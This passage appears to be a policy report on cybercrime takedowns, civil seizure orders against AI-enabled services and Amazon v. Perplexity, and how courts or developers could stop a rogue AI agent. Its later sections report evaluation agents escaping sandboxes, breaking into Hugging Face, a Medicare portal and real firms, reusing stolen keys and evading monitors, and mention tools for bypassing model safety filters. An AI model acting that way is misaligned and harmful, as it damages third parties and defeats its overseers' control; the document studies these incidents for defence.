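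Microsoft, however, says no single service replaced Tycoon 2FA at a comparable scale. Each company sees only the email that reaches its own customers, so both may be describing their own data correctly. Okta also found signs that some former Tycoon 2FA customers were moving to device-code phishing, in which the victim types a code into a genuine Microsoft page and unknowingly lets the criminal into the account.

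Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) says Tycoon 2FA's popularity likely stemmed from action against two earlier services, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. Microsoft had led both takedowns.

Seizures and rebuilding have had little visible effect on the total amount of phishing. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.6 billion in the second, a fall of about 8%. Tycoon 2FA can explain little of that fall, because even in late 2025 it averaged only 15.1 million emails a month. Over the same period, criminals made more fraudulent calls through Microsoft Teams, which by the end of June were nearly ten times as frequent as in mid-2025.

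### Measuring the activity averted

A deep fall in activity that lasts two days is hard to compare with a shallow one that lasts six weeks. Multiplying each fall's depth by its length puts both on one scale, the amount of normal activity that didn't happen.

CrowdStrike saw activity fall by 75% for two days, which prevented the equivalent of 1.5 days of normal activity, or 5% of a 30-day month. The first round of booter seizures reduced attacks by 20 to 40% for up to six weeks. If the reduction lasted all six weeks, it prevented the equivalent of 1.2 to 2.4 weeks of normal activity, or 5 to 9% of half a year.

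Microsoft's figures for Tycoon 2FA give a much larger result. At its February level, the service would have sent about 34.8 million emails from March to June. It sent about 15.9 million, which is 18.9 million fewer, or roughly 65 days of normal activity. Okta, by contrast, counted 2,101 attempts in two months, more than the 1,770 expected at the earlier rate.

| Takedown and data | Normal activity averted |
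|---|---|
| Tycoon 2FA, CrowdStrike | 1.5 days |
| Booters, first round, Vu and colleagues | 8 to 17 days |
| Tycoon 2FA, Microsoft | About 65 days by the end of June |
| Tycoon 2FA, Okta | None; about 11 days of extra activity by the end of April |

These results depend on the starting point. January was a quiet month for Tycoon 2FA, so using the average of January and February lowers Microsoft's result to about 55 days. The calculation also assumes activity would otherwise have stayed level, although the service had been shrinking since the previous summer. It also ignores growth at competitors, which could cancel most of the benefit to victims.

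Still, the scale helps in judging whether a takedown was worth the work. A takedown that takes a year to prepare and prevents two days of activity is worthwhile only if it also brings arrests, evidence or help for victims. A seizure that can be repeated every month with little work can be worthwhile even if it achieves much less each time.

### Named cases

The table below covers takedowns with some public evidence of what happened next. A dash marks a missing figure.

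| Takedown | First sign of return | Later strength |
|---|---|---|
| Rustock, March 2011 | None recorded by Microsoft | Offline |
| Kelihos, September 2011 | Still active in 2017, when US prosecutors acted against it | Tens of thousands of computers, against hundreds of thousands at its peak |
| ZeroAccess, December 2013 | Almost at once | Operators gave up, according to Microsoft |
| Trickbot, October 2020 | Police targeted it again in May 2024 | – |
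| Emotet, January 2021 | Almost a year | – |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | Within months | – |
| Storm-1152, December 2023 | New shop by July 2024 | Fraudulent sign-ups down about 60%, according to Microsoft |
| LockBit, 2024 | One week, according to Vu and colleagues | – |
| Lumma, May 2025 | No date, but Microsoft describes its action as ongoing | – |
| RaccoonO365, September 2025 | Seller advertising again within six days of the announcement | – |
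| Tycoon 2FA, March 2026 | Same day, according to CrowdStrike | 86% below February by June, on Microsoft's figures |
| Outsider, June 2026 | Within a month | Over 700 new domains, against more than 10,000 before |
| Amadey and StealC, June 2026 | StealC active in November; no date for Amadey | Police disabled more than 100 StealC servers in November |

Outsider is a phishing kit that sends its links by text message. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google sued its operators on 12 June and that the FBI seized the main servers, an online shop, about $100,000 and thousands of domains. The security company Group-IB then found more than 700 new domains. Group-IB had linked over 10,000 domains to the kit before the operation, but it had been tracking the kit's pages since December, so the two figures cover very different lengths of time.

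Most of the targets in the table returned, but this isn't a reliable measure of how often targets return, because the table includes only cases that companies, police and researchers chose to write about. They are more likely to report the return of a famous botnet than the continued absence of an obscure one, which makes returns look more common than they are. Microsoft's catalogue of its own cases has the opposite problem, because it describes dozens of successes and gives almost no dates of return.

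The apparent rate of rebuilding also depends on how long someone tracks the targets. The Emotet takedown would have counted as a lasting success after six months, but as a failure by the end of the year. StealC has had less than six months to recover from the first operation against it and only weeks to recover from the second.

Measuring how often targets rebuild also requires deciding what counts as the same target. The operators may return with new malware, or other criminals may buy the old code and use the familiar name. The difference matters a great deal for judging whether an operation put its targets out of business, though it may not matter to victims.

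### Microsoft's figures and other people's

Microsoft is the most frequent plaintiff and also publishes many of the results. In its catalogue, it reports that Emotet's role in cybercrime shrank after the takedown but omits the botnet's return. It also says that a series of actions "repeatedly weakened" Kelihos, which is consistent with records from other sources. The network still existed for prosecutors to act against in 2017, but it was much smaller.

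Microsoft's strongest claim of lasting success is that the operators of ZeroAccess gave up. This is plausible and, if true, would be an important example of persistence succeeding. However, Microsoft brought the case itself, and the catalogue includes no infection counts or traffic measurements to support the claim.

The 60% fall in fraudulent sign-ups after the Storm-1152 case is more useful, since Microsoft can count sign-ups for its own accounts better than anyone else. But the figure doesn't show how long the fall lasted or which months were compared. The group opened a new shop within eight months, so a figure from the first few weeks would be much less informative than one from the following summer.

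The figures for Tycoon 2FA are the best that Microsoft has published, because they cover a full year month by month. Microsoft reports a 92% decline "since the disruption operation began", measured against the average for the second half of 2025. But volume had already fallen 54% from December to January, before the seizure. Microsoft suggested that the holidays and its action against RedVDS, which many Tycoon 2FA customers used to send their emails, might explain that drop. Compared with February, the last month before the seizure, the decline was about 86%.

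That is still a very large fall, and Barracuda separately recorded a large one too. By the summer, there was therefore good evidence for Microsoft's claim that it had badly damaged the service. Its broader claim that customers didn't move elsewhere on a similar scale is harder to accept, given the growth of Mamba 2FA.

### What makes a takedown last

Four explanations come up repeatedly: arrests, cleaned machines, lost customers and repeated action. None of them accounts for all the cases.

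#### Arrests

An operator in prison can't register a new domain, and CrowdStrike argues that takedowns work less well without arrests or physical seizures. No one had reported arrests in the Tycoon 2FA case when the service recovered in March.

Police arrested seven people around the first round of seizures, but 23 booters did not return. Unless several of those people each ran a number of booters, most of the operators stopped without being arrested. One of these operators wrote the day after the seizure that the income was risky and that more police action was coming. Another offered the source code for sale.

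Arrests also tend to come too late to protect victims from the next service. Imprisoning a supplier may keep that supplier from returning, but customers can switch to another. Microsoft acted against Caffeine in November 2024, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced Abanoub Nady and other members of the group to two to three years in prison. By then, Tycoon 2FA's busiest months had passed.

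#### Cleaned machines

Police removed both Emotet and Qakbot from victims' computers, but that didn't prevent either botnet from returning.

Cleaning the infected computers may still have delayed the botnets' return. A booter needs a new domain, which takes hours to set up. A phishing service also needs hosting, which Tycoon 2FA found in a day or two. A botnet operator who has lost hundreds of thousands of infected computers has to infect new ones, and both botnets took months to come back. There are too few cases to separate the effect of cleaning from other differences, such as how much money the operators had left.

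Cleaning also matters because malware can outlast its operators. Vu and colleagues cite research showing that millions of computers still had Conficker years after defenders had taken over its domains, despite extensive efforts to clean them. Many routers infected with VPNFilter were still compromised two years after the action against it. Neither botnet had rebuilt, but measured by the number of infected machines, the work was far from finished.

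#### Lost customers

Criminal services depend on customers who pay in advance and can't complain to anyone if the service disappears. A seizure gives these customers reason to worry about their money and about who has their details. On the seized booters' Telegram channels, messages fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months, even though operators offered free extra days to make up for the downtime.

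Britain's National Crime Agency tried to increase this distrust by running fake booters, which recorded users' details and then warned them they were breaking the law. The fake sites drew 7,001 visits in the two months around the first round, peaking at 1,234 on 30 December, and were mostly inactive about a week later. Once the agency revealed them, people on a hacking forum began warning each other about traps. The researchers also found more fear of arrest there than in similar discussions five years earlier.

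Damaging one booter's reputation doesn't remove the demand for attacks, and attacks recovered even though the old booters' customers did not return. An earlier campaign aimed at customers may have worked better. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google advertisements that told people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. The advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

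#### Repeated action

The obvious response to operators who can return in a day is to seize their domains again. ZeroAccess is the best example of this working, if Microsoft's account is right. Kelihos took years of civil and criminal action. The second round of booter seizures had no measurable effect on attacks, but it came almost five months after the first and covered only 11 booters. Vu and colleagues suggest that wearing down the most committed operators may take more rounds.

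Operators use the delay between rounds of seizures to prepare. By May 2023 the booters could open a site on a new domain within two hours. Plaintiffs and police would have to act far more often than twice a year to keep such a site offline.

Operators also learn from repeated seizures which companies to avoid. Booters came to rely less on American registrars between the two rounds. Tycoon 2FA moved away from Cloudflare, and in the second quarter of 2026 more than 40% of its newly observed domains ended in .ru, Russia's country-code domain, where a US court order has little force.

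## Orders already made against AI services and agents

Microsoft has used civil seizure orders against two criminal services built around AI, and both seizures went much like the earlier cases against botnets and phishing services. Amazon sought a different kind of order, to keep another company's shopping agent out of its store. That company, however, came to court to fight the order and has won so far.

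### Storm-2139

Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models for business customers. A customer's software sends a key, a long string of characters, with each request, and Microsoft bills the owner of the key. Some customers leave their keys where anyone can find them.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, or FizzDogg, collected these exposed keys, sold access to the models and supplied tools for bypassing their safety filters. The news site teiss reports that the group gave buyers step-by-step guides and used proxy services to hide its activity. Buyers could generate images that Microsoft would have refused to make, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. There was also evidence that the group had targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

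Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024 and revoked the group's access. Revoking access alone was unlikely to stop the group, which could keep looking for other customers' keys, so the website that sold the access was a better target. Microsoft's revocation of Fox Tempest's certificates had the same limitation.

Microsoft sued in the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December 2024, about five months after the discovery. Its amended complaint relied on the main hacking law, trademark law and a copyright law against breaking digital locks. The court issued a restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website, aitism.net. Microsoft seized it within 22 days of suing, before the court unsealed the case. Microsoft's catalogue of cases refers to several domains, but teiss and The Record mention only one site.

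According to The Record, members of the group reacted to the seizure by blaming one another, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft said the disruption also helped its investigation. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four developers: Arian Yadegarnia in Iran, Alan Krysiak in Britain, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. The company was also preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and elsewhere.

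The effect on the trade in stolen keys is harder to judge. Microsoft says in its catalogue that it cut off the group's income, but gives no figures for sales or stolen keys before and after the seizure. Anyone who already had a working key could presumably have kept using it until the provider revoked it.

### EvilTokens

EvilTokens helped criminals take over email accounts and find ways to make money from them. Its customers stole tokens, the digital passes that keep someone signed in to an account. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* that the service used AI throughout the attack. EvilTokens opened in February 2026 and sold subscriptions on Telegram for $1,500 to join and then $500 a month.

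Once a customer was inside an email account, the service's AI tools found invoices and discussions of bank transfers, identified employees who could move money, and suggested whom to impersonate. This analysis is the slow part of the payment fraud that RedVDS customers committed.

CircleID's *Microsoft Disrupts EvilTokens AI Cybercrime Service Linked to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes* reports that the 12,000 inboxes belonged to more than 10,000 organisations, so the service's customers usually got into only one or two inboxes at each. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) lists estate agencies, banks and healthcare providers among the victims.

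Microsoft brought the case with Health-ISAC, again in the Eastern District of Virginia. With the court's permission, it seized 50 websites that ran the service and disabled more than 150 other domains. Its partners included Cloudflare, Coinbase, OpenAI and the hosting company Railway. OpenAI's involvement may mean that the service used its models. If so, OpenAI could have closed the service's accounts without a court order.

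Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, dates Microsoft's legal action to September. The case was announced on 22 September, within about three weeks of starting. EvilTokens had been running for about seven months by then, half as long as RaccoonO365 had run before its seizure.

London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on 11 September. Microsoft described them as alleged operators and said it believed others had supported the service. Police released both men on bail while the investigation continued.

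The arrests may make it harder for EvilTokens to return, but its customers could move to another supplier. Some may have already switched once, from Tycoon 2FA, because EvilTokens offered device-code phishing, the method that Okta saw some former Tycoon 2FA customers adopting that spring. Seizing the domains also doesn't cancel stolen tokens. Microsoft or the victim's IT staff would have to do that.

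Microsoft's catalogue also labels RedVDS, RaccoonO365 and Storm-1152 as AI abuse. RedVDS customers used AI to choose targets and write messages, RaccoonO365 added an AI product as it grew, and Storm-1152 used AI to help create fraudulent accounts. But AI made little difference to what the courts had to do, because they could order the seizure of a criminal's domains on the usual grounds regardless of the software used.

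### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Comet didn't signal to websites when a user had switched on the Assistant, which made the Assistant harder for Amazon to block. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed how the Assistant identified itself after Amazon first blocked it.

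Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon filed its complaint in San Francisco on 4 November 2025. The companies then contested the case for almost a year.

| Date | Event | Days since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues and asks for a preliminary injunction | 0 |
| 9 March 2026 | The district court grants the injunction | 125 |
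| 17 March | The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, puts the injunction on hold | 133 |
| 4 August | The Ninth Circuit cancels the injunction | 273 |
| 10 September | The Ninth Circuit refuses to reconsider | 310 |
| 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint | 321 |

The injunction prohibited Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* adds that Perplexity had to destroy any Amazon data its agents had obtained. Perplexity could have kept running Comet on other websites.

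The injunction never took effect. The district judge, Maxine Chesney, gave Perplexity seven days to ask the appeals court for a delay, and Perplexity appealed the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the injunction on the day it was due to start.

Judges in the botnet cases granted their first orders within about four days. Amazon waited 125 days because it asked for a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the other side, and Perplexity opposed it. Perplexity also had an address and a product to protect, so it was unlikely to disappear if it heard about the lawsuit. A plaintiff can expect a similar wait whenever the company behind an agent is willing to defend the agent in court.

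#### Why a platform may refuse a customer's agent

Judge Chesney relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it used that access to send promotional messages to their friends. The court held that Power Ventures broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

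The reasoning is that a user's permission covers the user's account, but the computers belong to the platform. An outsider therefore needs permission from both, and the platform can withdraw its permission at any time. Judge Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's. Amazon had also spent well over the required $5,000 on responding, including work on tools to block Comet.

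A practical argument for this rule is that the platform has to deal with the consequences if an agent damages its systems or leaks customers' details. When Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, it argued that website owners were best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions", according to MLex (2026). If a shop can't refuse careless agents, it has to rely on its customers not to use them.

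But a platform can also use the rule to keep out competitors. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and Perplexity said the lawsuit was meant to suppress a product that undermined Amazon's advertising. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) notes that Amazon could lose advertising revenue if fewer people look at its pages.

#### Why the appeals court disagreed

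The Ninth Circuit decided *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) on the question of who was using Amazon's computers, not whether Amazon could refuse permission. Smith, writing for the court, explained that only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions, but on the evidence before the court, they never connect to Amazon's servers.

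The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. Smith called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so someone else had to be responsible for the access, and the court decided it was the user. Perplexity was therefore unlikely to have broken the law, and Amazon's similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

The judges also worried that if Perplexity was hacking Amazon, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of helping. The act is mainly a criminal law, so courts read unclear wording in the defendant's favour, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to make these customers criminals.

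Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the court considered this too remote a threat to Amazon's reputation. Amazon also warned of security risks, but only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity argued that the expert had been unable to reproduce all the risks and that Perplexity had since dealt with them.

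The decision leaves *Power Ventures* in place. The court in that case assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers, so it never decided the question Perplexity raised. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the result but notes that it is narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or whether a company could control its agent so closely that the company itself gained access.

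Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, thinks this will lead courts to examine exactly what each provider does for its users. At some point the provider becomes responsible, but nobody yet knows where. Goldman also asks what Amazon could do to the users, now that the court has said they are the ones accessing its store.

The decision probably won't hinder ordinary botnet cases. They involve no willing user who could take responsibility for the access.

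#### After the ruling

The court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, the contract that its customers accept. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges refused to reconsider. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) says Amazon then relied on contract law instead of hacking law.

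In its amended complaint, Amazon accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a lot if the statement concerns how the Assistant reaches Amazon, because the August decision applies only to the facts before the court at the time.

Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, on 20 September. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

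Amazon didn't need a judge's approval or proof of harm to block Muse. The block took effect at once, whereas the lawsuit against Perplexity had not kept the Assistant out for a single day in more than ten months. But a platform can block only the agents it recognises, and only on its own site. If Meta disguised Muse better, Amazon might have to go back to court.

### What the orders depended on

In each case, the plaintiff could identify, or at least suspected, who was behind the system. Microsoft didn't have all the names when it sued Storm-2139, but somebody was clearly selling the access. Amazon could write to Perplexity directly. Each system also worked through something that stayed in one place long enough for a court to act on it.

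| System | Who was behind it | Fixed point | What an order would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Four named developers and others | The website that sold access | Stolen keys, until a provider revokes them |
| EvilTokens | Two alleged operators and probably others | More than 200 websites and domains | Stolen tokens and contacts on Telegram |
| Perplexity's Assistant | An American company | Perplexity's servers | Comet on every other website |

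Perplexity's servers are the hardest of these fixed points to replace. Storm-2139 could have opened another website, but the Assistant can't work without instructions from Perplexity. If the injunction had survived, Perplexity could probably have complied by programming its servers to refuse any task on Amazon's site. Amazon would not have needed help from a registry or hosting provider.

None of the plaintiffs needed an AI model switched off. Azure OpenAI, for example, could keep serving its paying customers while Microsoft seized the site that sold stolen access. The models were doing what people had asked. Storm-2139's customers wanted the images, EvilTokens subscribers wanted to find the invoices, and Comet's users wanted Comet to do their shopping. Cutting those people off from the service was enough to stop that use.

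## Whether the procedure would stop a rogue AI agent

A rogue AI agent may have no customer to cut off, because nobody asked for what it is doing. Stopping it requires reaching the model itself or the computers it works through. The steps are the same as for a botnet: detect the activity, identify the infrastructure, get a court order, carry it out and prevent a return. How well they work depends mostly on where the model is running.

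The agent may run on its developer's own service, as most commercial models do. It may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help, on rented servers. It may also run as copies on hacked machines, or on hardware the operator owns. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 all involved models under their developers' control, so they are good evidence about the first case. For the other three, the best guide is still the record of botnet takedowns.

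### The 2026 incidents

#### Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through flaws in a program that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

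OpenAI had an early chance to stop this on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the same test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the package program. They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC.

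The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring detected them. The company closed the flaws, removed the intruders' access and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing whose agents they were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the attack involved roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

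OpenAI noticed the problem separately, because agents were also attacking its own systems. An alert came in at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took full control of one of the underlying machines. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation.

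Stopping the runs was not enough. Overnight, responders also deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI had complete control of its machines and still needed ten days from the alert to find every version.

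#### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The models broke into three real organisations, which they mostly treated as part of the exercise.

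In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second case, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's security system automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real.

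The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

#### The Medicare portal

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has an online statistics portal. An OpenAI agent broke into it early on 19 June while researching medical spending, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which reconstructs the incident from government emails. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept its access.

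OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure.

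Nobody seems to have stopped this agent. It had presumably finished its task weeks before anyone looked.

| Incident | Who noticed | Who stopped it | From break-in to noticing | From noticing to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, seen by the victim | Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out | Within about 2½ days | – |
| Hugging Face, seen by the developer | OpenAI | OpenAI ended the test runs | 8 days | 5½ hours to begin; 10 days to find the last version |
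| Anthropic's three | Anthropic | PyPI removed the package; one model stopped by itself | Up to about 3 months | Remaining tests stopped the same day |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Nobody, as far as is known | Up to 54 days | – |

### Would a court order have helped?

Judges have usually issued a first order within about four days of a complaint. Hugging Face removed the agents in less time than that, so an order might have come too late even if the company had sued within minutes of the break-in. The agents started on one machine and gained administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to stop its own test.

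In the Medicare case, the government learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. Waiting one day for a judge would have added only about 1% to that delay.

Earlier detection would have made a difference in both cases, but a faster judge would not have. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since installed monitoring that reads its agents' reasoning. The company estimates that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Under that rule, the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June would probably have had to pause the test.

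Monitoring misses many attacks, though. When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system failed to catch 20 of the attacks even once, and it caught only eight of them all ten times. A company that relies on such a system may still learn of its agent's attack from the victim.

### Four places a model can run

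The table gives the quickest way to stop an agent in each situation.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it soonest | Is a court needed? | Closest earlier tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Only if the developer refuses | Microsoft closing accounts on its own cloud | The developer has to notice |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | The customer or the hosting provider | Often, to bind several providers at once | The Trickbot order | Providers abroad |
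| Copies on hacked machines | The machines' owners, or police | Yes, to remove them remotely | The Emotet and Qakbot takeovers | There may be no command system to capture |
| Operator's own hardware | The operator | Yes, if the operator refuses | The Rustock raids | Hardware abroad |

#### The developer's own service

The developer can monitor what its models are doing and switch them off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident, each in a separate sandbox. All of them depended on models that OpenAI was running, so twice as many would not have been much harder to stop.

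The agents had also built something close to a botnet inside Hugging Face. A script on the hacked machines fetched a file of commands every five seconds from a page on Hugging Face's own site. The script acted as the malware, the file as the command server, and the model as the operator. Hugging Face could remove the script and the file without knowing anything about the model, but only OpenAI could stop the model from trying again.

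A victim needs a court if the developer denies responsibility or refuses to act. The developer is a known company with assets, so it has good reason to obey an order, but it can also afford to fight one, as Perplexity did. A victim in immediate danger should therefore ask for a restraining order rather than wait for a preliminary injunction. The victim can give the developer a few hours' notice, because a company like OpenAI won't disappear in that time.

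To prevent a rogue agent's return, the developer has to switch off the model and cancel every password and key the agent touched, including those belonging to other companies. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent uses. It should work well for agents that a company has set up itself, but it can't cancel passwords an agent has stolen elsewhere.

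#### An open-weight model on rented servers

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't switch off that copy. The hosting provider or the customer who rents the server would have to shut it down, as with a botnet's command server.

A victim may not know what kind of model attacked it. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it couldn't say whether the intruder was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. It could have asked a commercial model's developer for help, but with an open-weight model it would have had to go through hosting companies. Whichever model is responsible, the practical course is to start with the network addresses in the victim's logs and contact the companies behind them.

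Hugging Face used AI to analyse logs of more than 17,000 events in hours, which it says would usually take days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Having such a model ready would help anyone who expects to prepare a court application quickly.

The Trickbot order is the best template for an order to stop a rogue AI agent, because it let Microsoft send providers new addresses without going back to the judge. Preserving the server's disk matters even more than in a botnet case, since its logs may be the only record of what the agent did.

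A customer whose agent goes rogue may be as alarmed as the victim, unlike a botnet operator. If the customer had given the agent a harmless task, they would probably shut it down after one phone call, and the provider knows whom to call. A call is safer than an email if the agent has access to the customer's inbox.

Large models also need far more computing power than a command server does, so fewer companies should be able to host one, and a sudden large customer should be easier to spot. But powerful hardware can be rented in many countries, including some beyond the reach of a US court.

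#### Copies on hacked machines

The FBI could use a remote-search warrant again, as it did against Qakbot. But the FBI's uninstaller reached victims' computers because Qakbot's malware ran any command sent by its command system.

A complete copy of an AI agent might run without instructions from any server. Police would then have to get into each machine separately or persuade its owner to act, which is much slower. The closest precedent is the clean-up of the Exchange servers, but the FBI could get into those through the web shell on each one.

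For now, the Hugging Face pattern, with small scripts on the hacked machines and the model somewhere else, seems more likely because most home computers couldn't run a very large model. In that case, investigators should trace the scripts' commands back to the model and treat it as the main target. They would still have to clean the hacked machines, but less urgently once no new commands were arriving.

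#### The operator's own hardware

An operator who owns the machines can turn them off. If the operator refuses, officers can seize the machines under a court order, as in the Rustock raids. In the meantime, the operator's internet provider can cut the connection, which would leave the model running but keep it from reaching anyone else.

Hardware abroad is much harder to seize. Foreign governments are slow to answer requests for legal assistance, and some will ignore them. Courts in the victims' countries could still order internet providers to block the operator's known IP addresses, as in the ZeroAccess case.

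Another approach is to put the control in the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but that the center thinks they need better protection against attack. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to put the mechanism in every such chip. Chips already in use would presumably keep working without a licence.

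### Whom to sue when nobody meant it

A court needs a legal wrong before it can order a seizure. This is easy to show in a botnet case, because the operators clearly intend to break into other people's computers. It would be harder to show in OpenAI's case, because the company was trying to keep its agents off the internet.

Finding a defendant is the simpler part. A victim would sue whoever developed or ran the agent, and could sue them as John Does if their identity is unknown, as in a botnet case.

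The harder part is showing that the defendant broke the law. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) focuses on a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. It argues that testing a model's hacking skills could be reckless if the model's safeguards are off and it is connected to outside networks. The paper cites a 1991 appeals court decision upholding the conviction of Robert Morris, whose program copied itself across university and military computers without further instructions from him. It also cites a 2021 decision in which another court allowed a claim that Porsche had broken the act with a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car's system.

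These cases are more useful on the question of damage than on the question of access. Morris deliberately released a program that would spread to other people's computers, and Porsche deliberately sent the update. The provision still requires intentional access, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to reach Hugging Face. No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

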